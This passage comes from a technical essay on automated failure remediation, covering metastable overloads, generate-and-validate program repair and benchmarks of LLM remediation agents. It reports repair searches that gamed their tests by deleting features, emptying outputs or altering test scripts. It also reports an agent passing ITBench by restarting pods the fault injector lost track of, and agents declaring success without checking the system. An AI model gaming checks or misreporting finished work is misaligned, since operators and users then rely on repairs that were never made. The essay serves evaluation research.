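Restarting would not have helped most of these programs. Pine, Mutt and Midnight Commander read the bad input from a mailbox or configuration file at startup, so a version that stopped at the error would stop again after every restart. Apache could replace its crashed processes, but under a stream of attacks the failure-oblivious version handled 5.7 times as many requests as the version that stopped and restarted. The researchers used the modified programs for their own mail, files and website, including nine months with Apache, and noticed nothing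 wrong. This is good evidence that the programs kept working, but weaker evidence that their output was always correct, since nobody checked all of it.

Invented values are riskier than discarded writes. Midnight Commander sometimes searches past the end of a block for a "/" character, and if the invented values never include one, the search never ends. The compiler therefore supplied a sequence that includes all the small integers, which ends the search but doesn't make the value correct. The sequence returns 0 and 1 most often because programs read those values most often.

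Suppose the checkout service stores shipping prices for ten parcel sizes, and an order arrives for an eleventh size. A version that stops at invalid reads rejects the order, and the alert counts a failed checkout. A failure-oblivious version may instead read a price of 0. The payment then succeeds, the monitor counts a healthy request, and the wrong total enters the invoice and the accounts. Rinard and colleagues were less willing to recommend their method for such programs, in which one error can affect much of the result, at least until someone could track which results depended on an invented value. Data structure repair, a related technique, does require programmers to specify what valid data look like.

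The compiler also had an option to log every invalid access. The log showed that Sendmail made a memory error each time it woke up to check for mail, even when not under attack. Rinard and colleagues acknowledged that "hiding errors is one of the primary goals of this research", and that developers who rely on such a mechanism may take less care. They suggested banning the mechanism during development. In production, the log serves the same purpose as the restart records if someone reads it.

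### Overload that outlasts its trigger

A restart clears only the state of the restarted program, so some failures survive it because other programs keep sustaining them. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its trigger is gone.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and whose clients send 30. A client that gets no answer resends its request every four steps. The server catches up after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one the queue contains so many repeats that the server spends much of its capacity on requests it has already answered. New requests then wait longer, which produces more repeats, and the backlog keeps growing even though demand is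 back to 30.

A small difference in the size or length of a disruption can determine whether a system recovers once the disruption ends. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) ran a three-server database at about 6,200 successful requests a second, then cut the main server's processing power by 80 percent for 10 seconds. After they restored full processing power, the database stayed at around 600 successful requests a second. It recovered when the cut lasted 9 seconds or was reduced to 78 percent. A remediation agent can therefore remove the trigger of a failure, such as a bad configuration change, and correctly confirm that it is gone while users still get errors.

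They also derive a load below which a system always recovers once the trigger has gone. Let *C* be its normal capacity, *w*ₗ the most by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load, and *w*꜀ the most by which overload can divide the capacity. The safe region is

normal load < *C* / (*w*ₗ × *w*꜀)

If clients retry at most twice, each request can become three, so *w*ₗ is 3. A service that can handle 300 requests a second, and whose capacity doesn't shrink under overload, is then safe only below 100. Operators usually run closer to capacity than this because spare servers cost money.

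Restarting a program relieves a metastable failure when the program holds the state that keeps the failure going. During a load test at Twitter, a core service built up a long queue. The queued requests filled its memory, so the service spent more time reclaiming memory and less time answering requests, and the queue grew. Operators reduced the load to its pre-test level, but the success rate kept falling and recovered only when they restarted the service, which emptied the queue.

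In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, restarting only the server would achieve less. It would empty the server's queue, but the clients would still hold their unanswered requests and would resend them all within four steps.

Restarts can also cause the failure. Suppose a database can answer 300 requests a second, and a cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, handles 90 percent of the traffic. Together they can serve 3,000 requests a second. A restarted cache is empty, so all 3,000 requests reach the database, ten times what it can handle. Requests then time out before their answers can be cached, so the cache stays empty. In one public incident involving the Cassandra database, engineers restarted servers one after another for maintenance. Each restarted server had to catch up on the updates it had missed while the others carried its load, and the overload sustained itself.

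Metastable failures have caused some of the worst outages on record. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues found 21 in public incident reports, though some are less certain because the reports lacked detail. They also counted at least 4 among the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 21. Engineers most often ended the failures by turning requests away, and sometimes by rebooting servers to clear their queues.

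After such a reboot, every health signal can be good, but the load, capacity and retry rule are unchanged, so the next surge can bring the system down again. Researchers disagree about what the open defect should describe. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues hold that the root cause is behaviour that emerges from sensible optimisations, rather than a specific bug or broken part. Farahbakhsh and colleagues insist that there is a fault, a cycle in which components that are stable on their own keep destabilising one another. The second view gives engineers something to fix. In the retry example, they can make the server answer new requests before repeats, or make clients wait longer after each attempt, and either change eliminates the failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes building models of a service to predict when it is vulnerable, so that engineers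 can find out before an outage.

A wrong diagnosis can make the next failure worse. In June 2014, storage servers in AWS's SimpleDB database overloaded a locking service with retries, then gave up and stopped serving data. Engineers attributed the failure to the servers giving up and decided that they should keep retrying. About a year later, a similar failure hit DynamoDB, another AWS database, whose storage servers kept retrying. Logging added to diagnose one failure can also worsen the next. After a retry overload at Spotify in April 2013, engineers added detailed logging of failed requests to find out what had happened. In June, another surge caused timeouts, and the new logging made every retry use more resources.

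## What happens when a search for repairs is scored by a test

After the SimpleDB outage, engineers settled on a cause and then chose a change to address it. Automatic program repair largely skips the diagnosis. In this approach, called generate-and-validate repair, a program makes many small changes to faulty source code, runs the project's tests on each version, and keeps a change that passes. The tests serve as the oracle, the standard for judging whether a repair succeeded, and are usually the only evidence of what the program should do. The patches survive as files, so researchers can examine them years later, which is rarely possible with a restarted server.

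### How GenProg finds a patch

GenProg, the best-known early system, uses genetic programming, a search that breeds candidate solutions over several generations. In 2012 Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, presented a version that could handle large C programs. It needs the faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails because of the fault. The tests that already pass represent behaviour that a patch should preserve. The search has five steps:

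1. GenProg records which statements each test executes. Statements that only failing tests reach get a weight of 1, statements that passing tests also reach get 0.1, and statements that no test reaches get 0.
2. It creates 40 candidate patches, each with one random edit. It picks a statement according to the weights, then deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. It writes no new code and only copies statements from elsewhere in the same program.
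3. It applies each patch and counts the tests that pass, using all the originally failing tests and a random tenth of the others. The originally failing tests count double. Patches with the best possible score on this sample then face the full set.
4. It selects high-scoring patches, combines their edits in pairs, and mutates the results to form the next generation.
5. It stops when a patch passes every test, or after 10 generations or 12 hours.

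Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg on 105 defects in eight open-source programs and reported that it repaired 55, at an average cost of $7.32 per repair. They compared two of its patches with the developers' own and found them functionally equivalent. They acknowledged that they had not inspected all 318 distinct patches, and that developers would have to validate any patch the tool produced.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples of searches like this gaming their tests. GenProg "fixed" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, an evolved program deleted the files that held the expected output.

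### Tests that ignored the output

In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues at MIT checked whether GenProg's patches did what the 2012 results implied (*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*). They applied each patch from GenProg and two related systems, RSRepair and AE, then ran the program on the test inputs and compared its output with the correct output. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of GenProg's reported patches gave correct output even on those inputs.

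The cause was a weak proxy, Qi and colleagues' term for an acceptance test that checks some easier property instead of correct output. Of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, which by convention is 0 if nothing went wrong. A patched tool could therefore produce a wrong image and pass. Of the 155 libtiff patches in GenProg's results, 137 failed once someone looked at the output. The checkout service's health page is also a weak proxy.

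The test script for php, a programming language, was itself a php program, and GenProg's test harness ran it with the patched version of php. A patch could therefore change the behaviour of the script that tested it, for example by making the script exit with code 0 although a test had failed. The harness also read only part of the exit code, so it could accept a patch that crashed the script. When Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, only 29 of the 196 reported php patches passed. A remediation agent with permission to edit alerts can likewise change how its own repairs are measured.

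A patch that passes every available test is called plausible, whether or not it is correct. Qi and colleagues examined each plausible patch and wrote a new test to expose the error in each incorrect one they found.

| System | Defects tried | Reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
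| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Counting all 105 defects is somewhat unfair to these systems, because 36 were deliberate changes of functionality with no bug to fix, but the result is still poor without them. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) attributes the gap between 55 and 2 to different definitions of repair, bugs whose correct behaviour is underspecified, and possibly subjective judgments of patches. These reasons explain only part of the gap, since 37 of the 55 fail even under the looser definition. The same paper found that a Java version of GenProg correctly repaired 5 of 224 bugs, so the method can find real repairs but rarely does.

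### Removing the feature that fails

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion. Each one removed a statement or block, or inserted a "return" or "exit" that kept the following code from running. Qi and colleagues describe a common case in which a feature has a bug and the only test that uses the feature is the one that exposes the bug. Deleting the feature makes that test pass and causes no other test to fail.

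Researchers built Kali, a system that can do almost nothing except delete functionality, to find out how much of GenProg's success came from deletion. Kali removes a statement, inserts a return, or forces a condition to be always true or always false. It found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many of each as any of the three earlier systems. It needed fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, whereas the earlier systems appear to have searched tens of thousands. Deletion is the right fix for a few bugs. For two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers' own fix also only deleted an "if" statement.

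The wrong patches opened security holes and broke working features. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow, an error in which a number grows too large for the space that holds it. The patches removed the check, which reopened a known security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. A patch for another program removed a check that prevented a buffer overflow. Others left gzip unable to decompress ordinary files and php unable to set array elements to whole numbers. Some stopped a memory error by removing the code that frees memory, which replaced an immediate failure with a memory leak like the checkout service's.

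A wrong patch is dangerous to apply automatically, but it can still help a developer who knows that it may be wrong. Kali's deletions often affected the same line or function as the developers' eventual fix, and Qi and colleagues recommend using them as clues to a defect's location.

### What better tests changed

Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found 13 new patches for two of these defects, and all 13 were wrong. After they added two more tests and reran it, GenProg found no patches.

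Stronger tests can reject wrong patches, but the search must still be able to construct a correct one. SPR, a later system, had correct patches among its candidates for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have constructed only 3 of them. GenProg's score also guided the search poorly. For most defects only one test failed at the start, so the unpatched program was already one test short of a perfect score and the search could not recognise partial progress. Qi and colleagues note that genetic search can then become little better than random search.

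Better tests do help when the search can produce correct patches. For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues, including GenProg's lead author, collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from a first-year programming course. Each program had two independent sets of tests. The researchers gave GenProg one set and judged its patches by the other. The median patch passed all the tests GenProg was given and 75 percent of the held-out tests. Patches passed more of the held-out tests when GenProg was given a fuller set.

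This kind of failure is called overfitting, because the patch fits the visible tests too closely and does not generalise. The students, who could see how many tests their programs passed but not the tests themselves, also overfitted. Smith and colleagues also found that when a program already passed most tests, repair was at least as likely to break held-out behaviour as to fix it. The same risk may apply to production services, which usually do most things correctly even during an incident.

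### How wrong patches crowd out correct ones

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured how rare correct patches are. They studied their own systems SPR, which tests candidate patches in an order set by hand-written rules, and Prophet, which uses an order learned from human patches. They excluded the 36 deliberate changes and built 16 search spaces, or sets of possible patches, for each of the other 69 defects, 1,104 in all. The spaces differed in how many statements the systems could edit and what edits they could make.

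For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the spaces contained a correct patch. No defect had more than 4 correct patches in any space, and most of those with a correct patch had only 1. Wrong patches that passed every test were typically hundreds to a thousand times more common, but only tens of times more common for php. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to php's 8,471 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the study had.

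A short formula shows why even good tests can leave mostly wrong patches. Suppose a search examines *C* correct candidates and *W* wrong ones. Let *f* be the false-accept rate, the share of wrong candidates that pass the tests. If every correct candidate passes, the tests accept *C* + *fW* candidates, and the share of these that are correct is

*C* / (*C* + *fW*)

If a search produces 1 correct patch and 10,000 wrong ones, tests with a false-accept rate of 1 percent will accept the correct patch and 100 wrong ones. Only 1 in 101 accepted patches, or about 1 percent, is then correct. If the false-accept rate falls to 0.01 percent, the tests accept one wrong patch, and 50 percent of accepted patches are correct. Reaching 90 percent requires a false-accept rate of no more than 1 in 90,000. If the search tries candidates in random order, the formula also gives the chance that the first accepted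 patch is correct.

Few of the plausible patches Prophet found were correct. With its standard search space and a 12-hour limit, it found 285 plausible patches for the php defects, of which 18 (about 6 percent) were correct. For the other programs it found 2,564, of which 7 (about 0.3 percent) were correct. These totals combine defects with very different numbers of patches, so the percentages aren't the odds that a plausible patch for any one defect is correct.

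Searching a larger space can produce fewer correct repairs. The largest space contained correct patches for 24 defects, compared with 19 for the standard space, but the number of defects for which Prophet's first plausible patch was correct fell from 15 to 6. Long and Rinard explain that the larger space contained more wrong patches that passed the tests before the search reached a correct one, and that it took so long to test that the search sometimes ran out of time.

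The same arithmetic applies to a remediation agent that tries one action after another until an alert clears. Suppose the agent has ten possible actions for the leaking checkout service, and one fixes the bug. Four others also clear the alert: restarting the service, enlarging the connection pool, disabling the checkout and raising the alert's limit. Here *C* is 1, *W* is 9 and *f* is 4/9, so an agent that picks at random among the actions that clear the alert fixes the bug one time in five. The agent has only ten actions to search, but an alert is a much weaker check than php's 8,471 tests.

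### Evidence from outside the tests

The formula treats all accepted patches as equally likely to be correct. A system can do better if it has evidence besides the test results. In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard trained Prophet on human-written patches from other projects. Prophet learned to estimate how likely a patch is to be correct from the edit and the code around it. It tests the most promising candidates first. Its first plausible patch was correct for 15 of the 69 defects, compared with 11 for SPR, which orders the same candidates by hand-written rules.

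One php bug shows how the learned ranking helps. The interpreter printed an error message when a program checked whether a string had a character at a position past its end. The correct patch suppresses the message in that case. A wrong patch returns from the function at the same point, so it also skips the lines that store the result. Both patches passed all 6,957 tests because the test that exposed the bug didn't check the stored result. Prophet ranked the wrong patch lower because its model penalises inserting a return before a later assignment.

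Such rankings may not transfer to new kinds of patch. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers validate repairs. In one study, researchers tested nine existing methods for telling correct patches from incorrect ones, using 1,988 plausible patches from a newer repair tool, only 83 of which were correct. Methods based on similarity or machine learning did worse than they had on the patches used to develop them.

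Specifications offer stronger evidence than tests because they state what the program should do for all inputs. AutoFix-E repairs programs in Eiffel, a language in which programmers write down the conditions that must hold before and after each routine. ClearView instead learns such conditions from normal runs. Most programs have no written specification, but a repair system can still require some properties of any program, such as not crashing and not misusing memory. Opad, a tool from Wu and colleagues, checks for these two. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but adding it to SPR produced only one more correct repair. As in the GenProg reruns, rejecting wrong patches helped little when the search couldn't reach a correct one.

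### Patches written by LLM agents

LLM agents search for repairs differently from GenProg. They read a bug report and the surrounding code, then write new code, often after running tests of their own. But a patch still counts as a success if it passes the tests used to score it. The standard benchmark, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. The agent receives the issue and the code, but not the tests used to score its patch. Many developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for quality.

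Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches that three leading tools produced and that passed SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 68 of the patches (7.8 percent) failed at least one test that the developers' own fix passed.

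They then looked for errors that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses an LLM to write tests that the agent's patch passes and the developers' patch fails, or the reverse. It found a difference for 29.6 percent of the patches. Not every difference is an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. Extrapolating from the sample, they estimated that 11 percent of all accepted patches were wrong, which would inflate the tools' success rates by about 6 percentage points. The estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong, so it is too low if any of the 51 undecided patches were wrong.

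One of the wrong patches closely resembles those that removed libtiff's overflow check. Sympy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off automatic evaluation, it also rejected valid points, because the function that looks for an imaginary part returned a value that always counted as true. The developers corrected how the check used that value. The patch from an agent named CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the error but let sympy accept imaginary coordinates.

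The agents still do much better than GenProg overall. GenProg found a correct patch for only 2 of the 18 defects it plausibly patched, whereas most of the agents' accepted patches may well be correct. An LLM improves the ratio of *C* to *W* in the formula before any test runs, because it proposes far fewer absurd changes. Its errors also differ. Among the 77 inspected patches, 27 percent diverged because the agent had added behaviour that the developers' patch lacked, and only 5 percent because it had left something out.

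Stronger tests have since raised the number of suspect patches. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two weaknesses in SWE-bench's tests: coverage gaps, where no test runs the changed code, and semantic blind spots, where a test runs the code but checks it too superficially. To find blind spots, its method creates wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests that reject them. Wu and colleagues report that the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20 percent. Not every rejected patch is wrong, since a new test can itself be mistaken.

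The trouble GenProg had with test harnesses also persists. SWE-bench uses a program to read test logs and determine which tests passed. UTBoost, another study in the review, corrected errors in that program, and that correction alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

Tests that an agent writes for itself are less independent, because a misunderstanding of the issue can affect both the patch and the test. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which two models wrote patches and a separate tool generated tests that the models could use to revise their patches. The experimenters then ran the patches against tests the models had not seen.

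| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of these, failed the withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision produced more good patches, but about three-fifths of the apparent gain was false. Across the two models, the number of patches that passed the visible tests rose by 44, while the number that passed those tests but failed the withheld ones rose by 27. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones may do better on this task. The experiment still gives a good reason to keep some checks out of a repair loop, because a check that has guided the revisions is weaker evidence that they worked.

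### Checks that reject correct repairs

A stricter test can reject a patch that solves the problem in a different way, because it may demand a detail that the issue never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message. SWE-ABS found new tests tied to the developers' particular solution in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them before its main evaluation.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looks for this problem in benchmarks of the same type. It uses two automated judges to flag tasks whose tests seem to require more than the specification does. On flagged tasks, 90 percent of the 2,434 failing patches broke no existing behaviour and failed only the tests for the new requirement. On tasks that neither judge flagged, the same was true of 51 percent of the 812 failing patches. Overspecified tests would produce this pattern, but tasks that are hard to understand could produce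 it too.

Few generated tests avoid both accepting wrong patches and rejecting correct ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 619 tasks and 82,579 patches from coding agents. A good set of tests must fail on the faulty program, pass on the developers' fix, accept the correct patches and reject the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues report that the best configuration met the first two conditions on 59 percent of tasks, but all four on only 9 percent. The full standard is strict because one misjudged patch fails the whole task. Lu and colleagues also used these scores to choose training examples for a model, which roughly tripled the rate at which its tests met the full standard and improved its own repairs.

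A check that wrongly rejects correct repairs also changes what a search returns. If the only correct candidate fails, *C* in the formula drops to 0 and every accepted candidate is wrong. Suppose the shop accepts a repair of the checkout service only if the number of payments returns to normal within a minute. Customers who gave up during the outage may take longer to come back, so an agent that has fixed the leak would fail the check. It might then undo the fix and try other actions until one happened to coincide with the customers' return.

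## What benchmarks show when an LLM agent is judged by a cleared alert

A remediation agent changes a running service, so a realistic test of the agent needs a running service too. Since 2024, several groups have built benchmarks that start a small online service, break it on purpose, give an LLM agent the tools an on-call engineer would have, and score the state in which the agent leaves the service. Their definitions of a repaired service differ, and in one benchmark an agent passed 8 of 18 problems by restarting whatever was failing.

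### An agent at work

*AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2024), one of the first of these benchmarks, runs applications such as a hotel-booking site on Kubernetes, sends them simulated traffic and injects faults. One fault revokes the administrator's rights to the database of hotel locations, so the service that reads from it starts to log errors. The agent gets a description of the application and a short list of tools. It can fetch logs, metrics such as memory use over time, and traces, which record each request's path through the services. It can also run shell commands, including ones that change the system. After each command it reads the output and chooses the next, until it submits its answer or runs out of steps.

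Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) classified every tool call agents made in *SREGym*, a later benchmark. Between 60 and 72 percent of the calls only read the state of the cluster, and agents ran about 19 to 28 such commands before their first change. When two general-purpose coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, did make changes, they most often used the Kubernetes command that restarts a service, which made up 29 to 40 percent of their changes. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, more often edited settings.

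The agent also decides when it has finished, and its judgment is unreliable. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, labelled the mistakes in 310 recorded runs by Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. They report that agents consistently "declare victory" without checking the system's actual state. Faulty verification was 52 percent more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. How much harm it does is less clear, because the article also lists it among the flaws from which runs can recover. The article recommends requiring outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent may stop. A cleared alert is better evidence than the agent's own word, but a restart can clear an alert without fixing the underlying fault.

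### Three definitions of a repaired service

An AIOpsLab mitigation problem can have several good solutions, so the benchmark does not require a particular one. Its evaluator checks the state of the whole system, not only the faulty component, because the agent may have damaged something else during the repair.

To resolve an incident in *ITBench*, a benchmark from IBM and the University of Illinois, an agent has to clear the events that triggered it, such as the alert "High Error Rate on adservice". Jha, Arora and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the agent sees only a proxy for the system's true state, yet the goal they set is a change in that proxy. This weakness was easy to overlook at first because agents rarely reached even that goal. They resolved 13.8 percent of the incidents in the first version and 11.4 percent in the enlarged version that appeared at a conference later that year.

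SREGym, released in May 2026, is a benchmark of 90 problems in site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping online services running. Each problem has its own oracle, which checks that the injected fault is gone and the system has recovered. The oracle measures how many user requests succeed and inspects the application's processes and the cluster. If an overload might return, the oracle keeps monitoring long enough to tell whether the recovery lasts.

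The leaking checkout service shows the practical difference.

| Benchmark | What has to hold after a mitigation | The checkout service one minute after a restart |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | The whole system is in a good state | Passes, unless the check counts free connections |
| ITBench | The alert that started the incident has cleared | Passes |
| SREGym | The fault is gone, and users and the cluster are healthy | Fails, because the bug is still there |

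### Eight problems that a restart solved

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that can undo a failed attempt and try something else, up to nine times. It stops when the alert has cleared, user requests succeed, and the system's components report that they are healthy. With GPT-4o (the August 2024 version), it solved 9 of 13 mitigation problems on AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 on ITBench, the two older benchmarks. ITBench's own reference agent scored 9.2 percent with GPT-4o.

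The researchers then read the records of Stratus's actions and found that it had corrected the root cause or the triggering condition in the AIOpsLab problems it solved. In eight ITBench problems, however, it had restarted the failing pods one by one. A pod is the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program, and a restarted pod is in effect a new one. ITBench's fault injector had been acting on the old pod and did not recognise its replacement, so the fault disappeared. Chen, Pan and colleagues warn that this strategy may not work in practice, especially against misconfigurations and hardware defects, which persist after a restart.

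If the nine problems that Stratus solved with GPT-4o include all eight of these, it solved only one other, or about 6 percent of the 18 problems. That is below the reference agent's 9.2 percent. The comparison is rough, because Stratus might have found other repairs if restarts had failed, and the reference agent may also have restarted pods. Still, the reported 5.4-fold improvement does not show that Stratus is 5.4 times better at repair.

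Clark and colleagues conclude that a generic loop that restarts pods can "solve" 8 of the 18 problems, clearing the alert without fixing the defect. They cite the Stratus result for this, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. Such a loop needs no language model and would score 44 percent, compared with 28 percent for Stratus with Llama 3.3 and 19.4 percent with GPT-4o mini. Similarly, Kali, which does almost nothing except delete code, did as well as GenProg.

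In addition to a cleared alert, Stratus required user requests to succeed and components to be healthy. The restarts met all these conditions, and the service worked again inside the test. The simulated fault was a larger flaw than the alert check because it was easier to remove than the real fault it stood for. A stricter health check might have passed the same eight repairs.

SREGym therefore changes the faults as well as the oracle. Many benchmarks use chaos-engineering tools, which were built to test whether a system can withstand disruption. These tools kill pods or drop network packets, and the only true remedy is to switch the tool off. SREGym instead plants defects such as a wrong port number in a service's configuration, which remain when a pod is replaced because the new pod reads the same configuration. It also hides its fault injector from the agent, whereas in AIOpsLab and ITBench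 the injector runs as an identifiable pod that an agent could find and disable. Even without an agent, Kubernetes' automatic recovery may mask a fault soon after injection. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a diagnosis benchmark, checks for this before accepting a case.

The eight restarts show that ITBench accepted repairs that would often fail in production, but they are weak evidence of why Stratus chose them. Restarting a failing pod is an ordinary first response, and an agent that had never noticed the injector would issue the same commands. The choice therefore need not have been deliberate, although it sounds so when Chen, Pan and colleagues write that Stratus "exploits an observation" about the injected faults. Stratus also retries until its checks pass, so even random actions would tend to end on a restart in these problems. The same agent with the same model repaired real causes in AIOpsLab,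 which suggests that the test shaped the result, although the two sets of problems differ in other ways. Evidence of reward hacking would have to come from the agent's reasoning, for example a statement that the fault would survive in a real system and that the restart would pass anyway.

### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

SREGym requires each agent to write a diagnosis before it submits its repair, and scores the two separately. An agent can therefore receive credit for a repair even if it misidentified the fault. The table gives the results for runs without added disturbances. The last column is derived from the others.

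| Agent and model | Right diagnosis | Successful mitigation | Success after a right diagnosis | Success after a wrong diagnosis | Share of successes that followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 89.2% | 61.5% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 83.6% | 54.1% | 20% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 76.2% | 34.6% | 16% |
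| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 67.9% | 21.7% | 32% |

Each agent tried each of the 90 problems three times, for 270 runs. In the first row, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 diagnosed the problem correctly in 166 runs, or 61.5 percent, and repaired 148 of those, a success rate of 0.892. It misdiagnosed the other 104 and repaired 64 of those, a rate of 0.615, which matches the diagnosis rate only by coincidence. So 64 of its 212 successes, about 30 percent, followed a wrong diagnosis.

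These 64 need not be false repairs, because SREGym's oracle checked each one against the live system, and a cleared alert alone is not enough to pass. An agent can correct itself after submitting a wrong diagnosis. Stratus made 3.82 mitigation attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a right one, because the failure persisted and it formed new hypotheses. In other runs, an agent recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy, which happened to be correct.

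The standard for a correct diagnosis is also strict. Another LLM answers nine yes-or-no questions about the agent's explanation, such as whether it names the right component and includes everything the fault affected. At least seven answers must be yes for the diagnosis to pass. An agent can find the faulty component and still fail if it also blames a healthy one. The LLM's verdict matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses.

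A good mitigation doesn't require a full diagnosis, as microreboots show, but knowing the cause helps. Across SREGym's agents, success rates were 25 to 46 percentage points lower after a wrong diagnosis.

False repairs seem most likely among SREGym's 13 problems with new kinds of failure, including hardware faults and metastable overloads. Each agent made 39 runs on these problems without disturbances. A wrong diagnosis preceded 18 of Claude Code's 29 successful repairs, 16 of 23 for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, and 10 of 16 for Codex. These proportions are far higher than on the full benchmark. Each metastable problem combines a trigger, such as overly aggressive retry settings, with a limit on processing power or memory that produces no error message. No agent identified how the two interact, but some runs passed after the agent corrected the settings and restarted the services. If the limit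 stayed in place, those systems were working again but had less room to absorb the next surge.

Disturbances made the agents' successes harder to interpret. Clark and colleagues repeated the runs while injecting two brief, unrelated problems every five minutes, such as a pod that crashes and recovers by itself. Every agent diagnosed fewer faults correctly, and the share of successes that followed a wrong diagnosis rose to between 26 and 36 percent. Agents tended to treat the first plausible abnormality as the cause. In one problem, a service in an online shop lacked a setting it needed, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected that service. Stratus attributed the fault to another service that had little memory and raised its memory limit, which left the real fault in place. SREGym's oracle can detect a failed repair like this. An alert on a passing disturbance could not, because a two-minute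 disturbance ends whatever the agent does, and the alert then clears as if the agent had fixed it.

The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, so the success rates probably understate what current agents can do. According to Clark and colleagues, there are also reported SREGym results for two commercial agents released in October 2026, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0. Newer live benchmarks include *Incident-Arena* (2026) and *SRE-Marathon* (2026). In SRE-Marathon, faults keep arriving and can overlap, so the agent's work doesn't end when one alert clears. Better models will raise the scores, but they won't make a weak oracle more informative. An agent better at finding restarts that work would also have gained points on ITBench.

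### A right diagnosis and a wrong repair

When a cleared alert is weak evidence of repair, a correct diagnosis is not a good substitute, according to *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026). The paper's benchmark, R2Act, appeared in July 2026 and contains 302 incidents from a demonstration shop running on Kubernetes. The researchers injected each fault, recorded logs, events, metrics and the state of the cluster, and then removed the fault. A model reads this record, names the faulty service and the fault type, and proposes a repair.

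R2Act scores the proposed repair against a list for that incident. The repair must use a valid action, which is one that would remove this particular fault. It must also apply that action to an admissible target, which is a part of the system where the action makes sense under the incident's constraints. Some actions need further details.

| Type of fault | Valid action | What the plan must specify |
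|---|---|---|
| Failed pod or network delay | Restart the service | The service |
| Overloaded processor | Run more copies | The service and the number of copies |
| Memory pressure | Raise the memory limit | The service and its new limit |
| Failed or aborted web requests | Restore an earlier configuration | The route or configuration concerned |
| Failed name lookup (DNS) | Repair the lookup | The service and the dependency it cannot find |

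In one incident, the shopping-cart service could not look up other services through DNS, the system that translates a service's name into a network address. The cart is the right service to name in a diagnosis, but restarting it would not fix the broken lookup rule.

The strongest models used retrieval, meaning a program looked up related material and added it to the prompt. They came from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families, but the results don't include version numbers. They named the faulty service in 91.4 to 99.7 percent of incidents but proposed a valid repair in only 36.8 to 60.3 percent. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5 to 62.0 percent of its repairs were invalid. About two-thirds of all invalid plans used the wrong action. Most of the rest used a plausible action but were incomplete or malformed, and wrong targets were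 rare.

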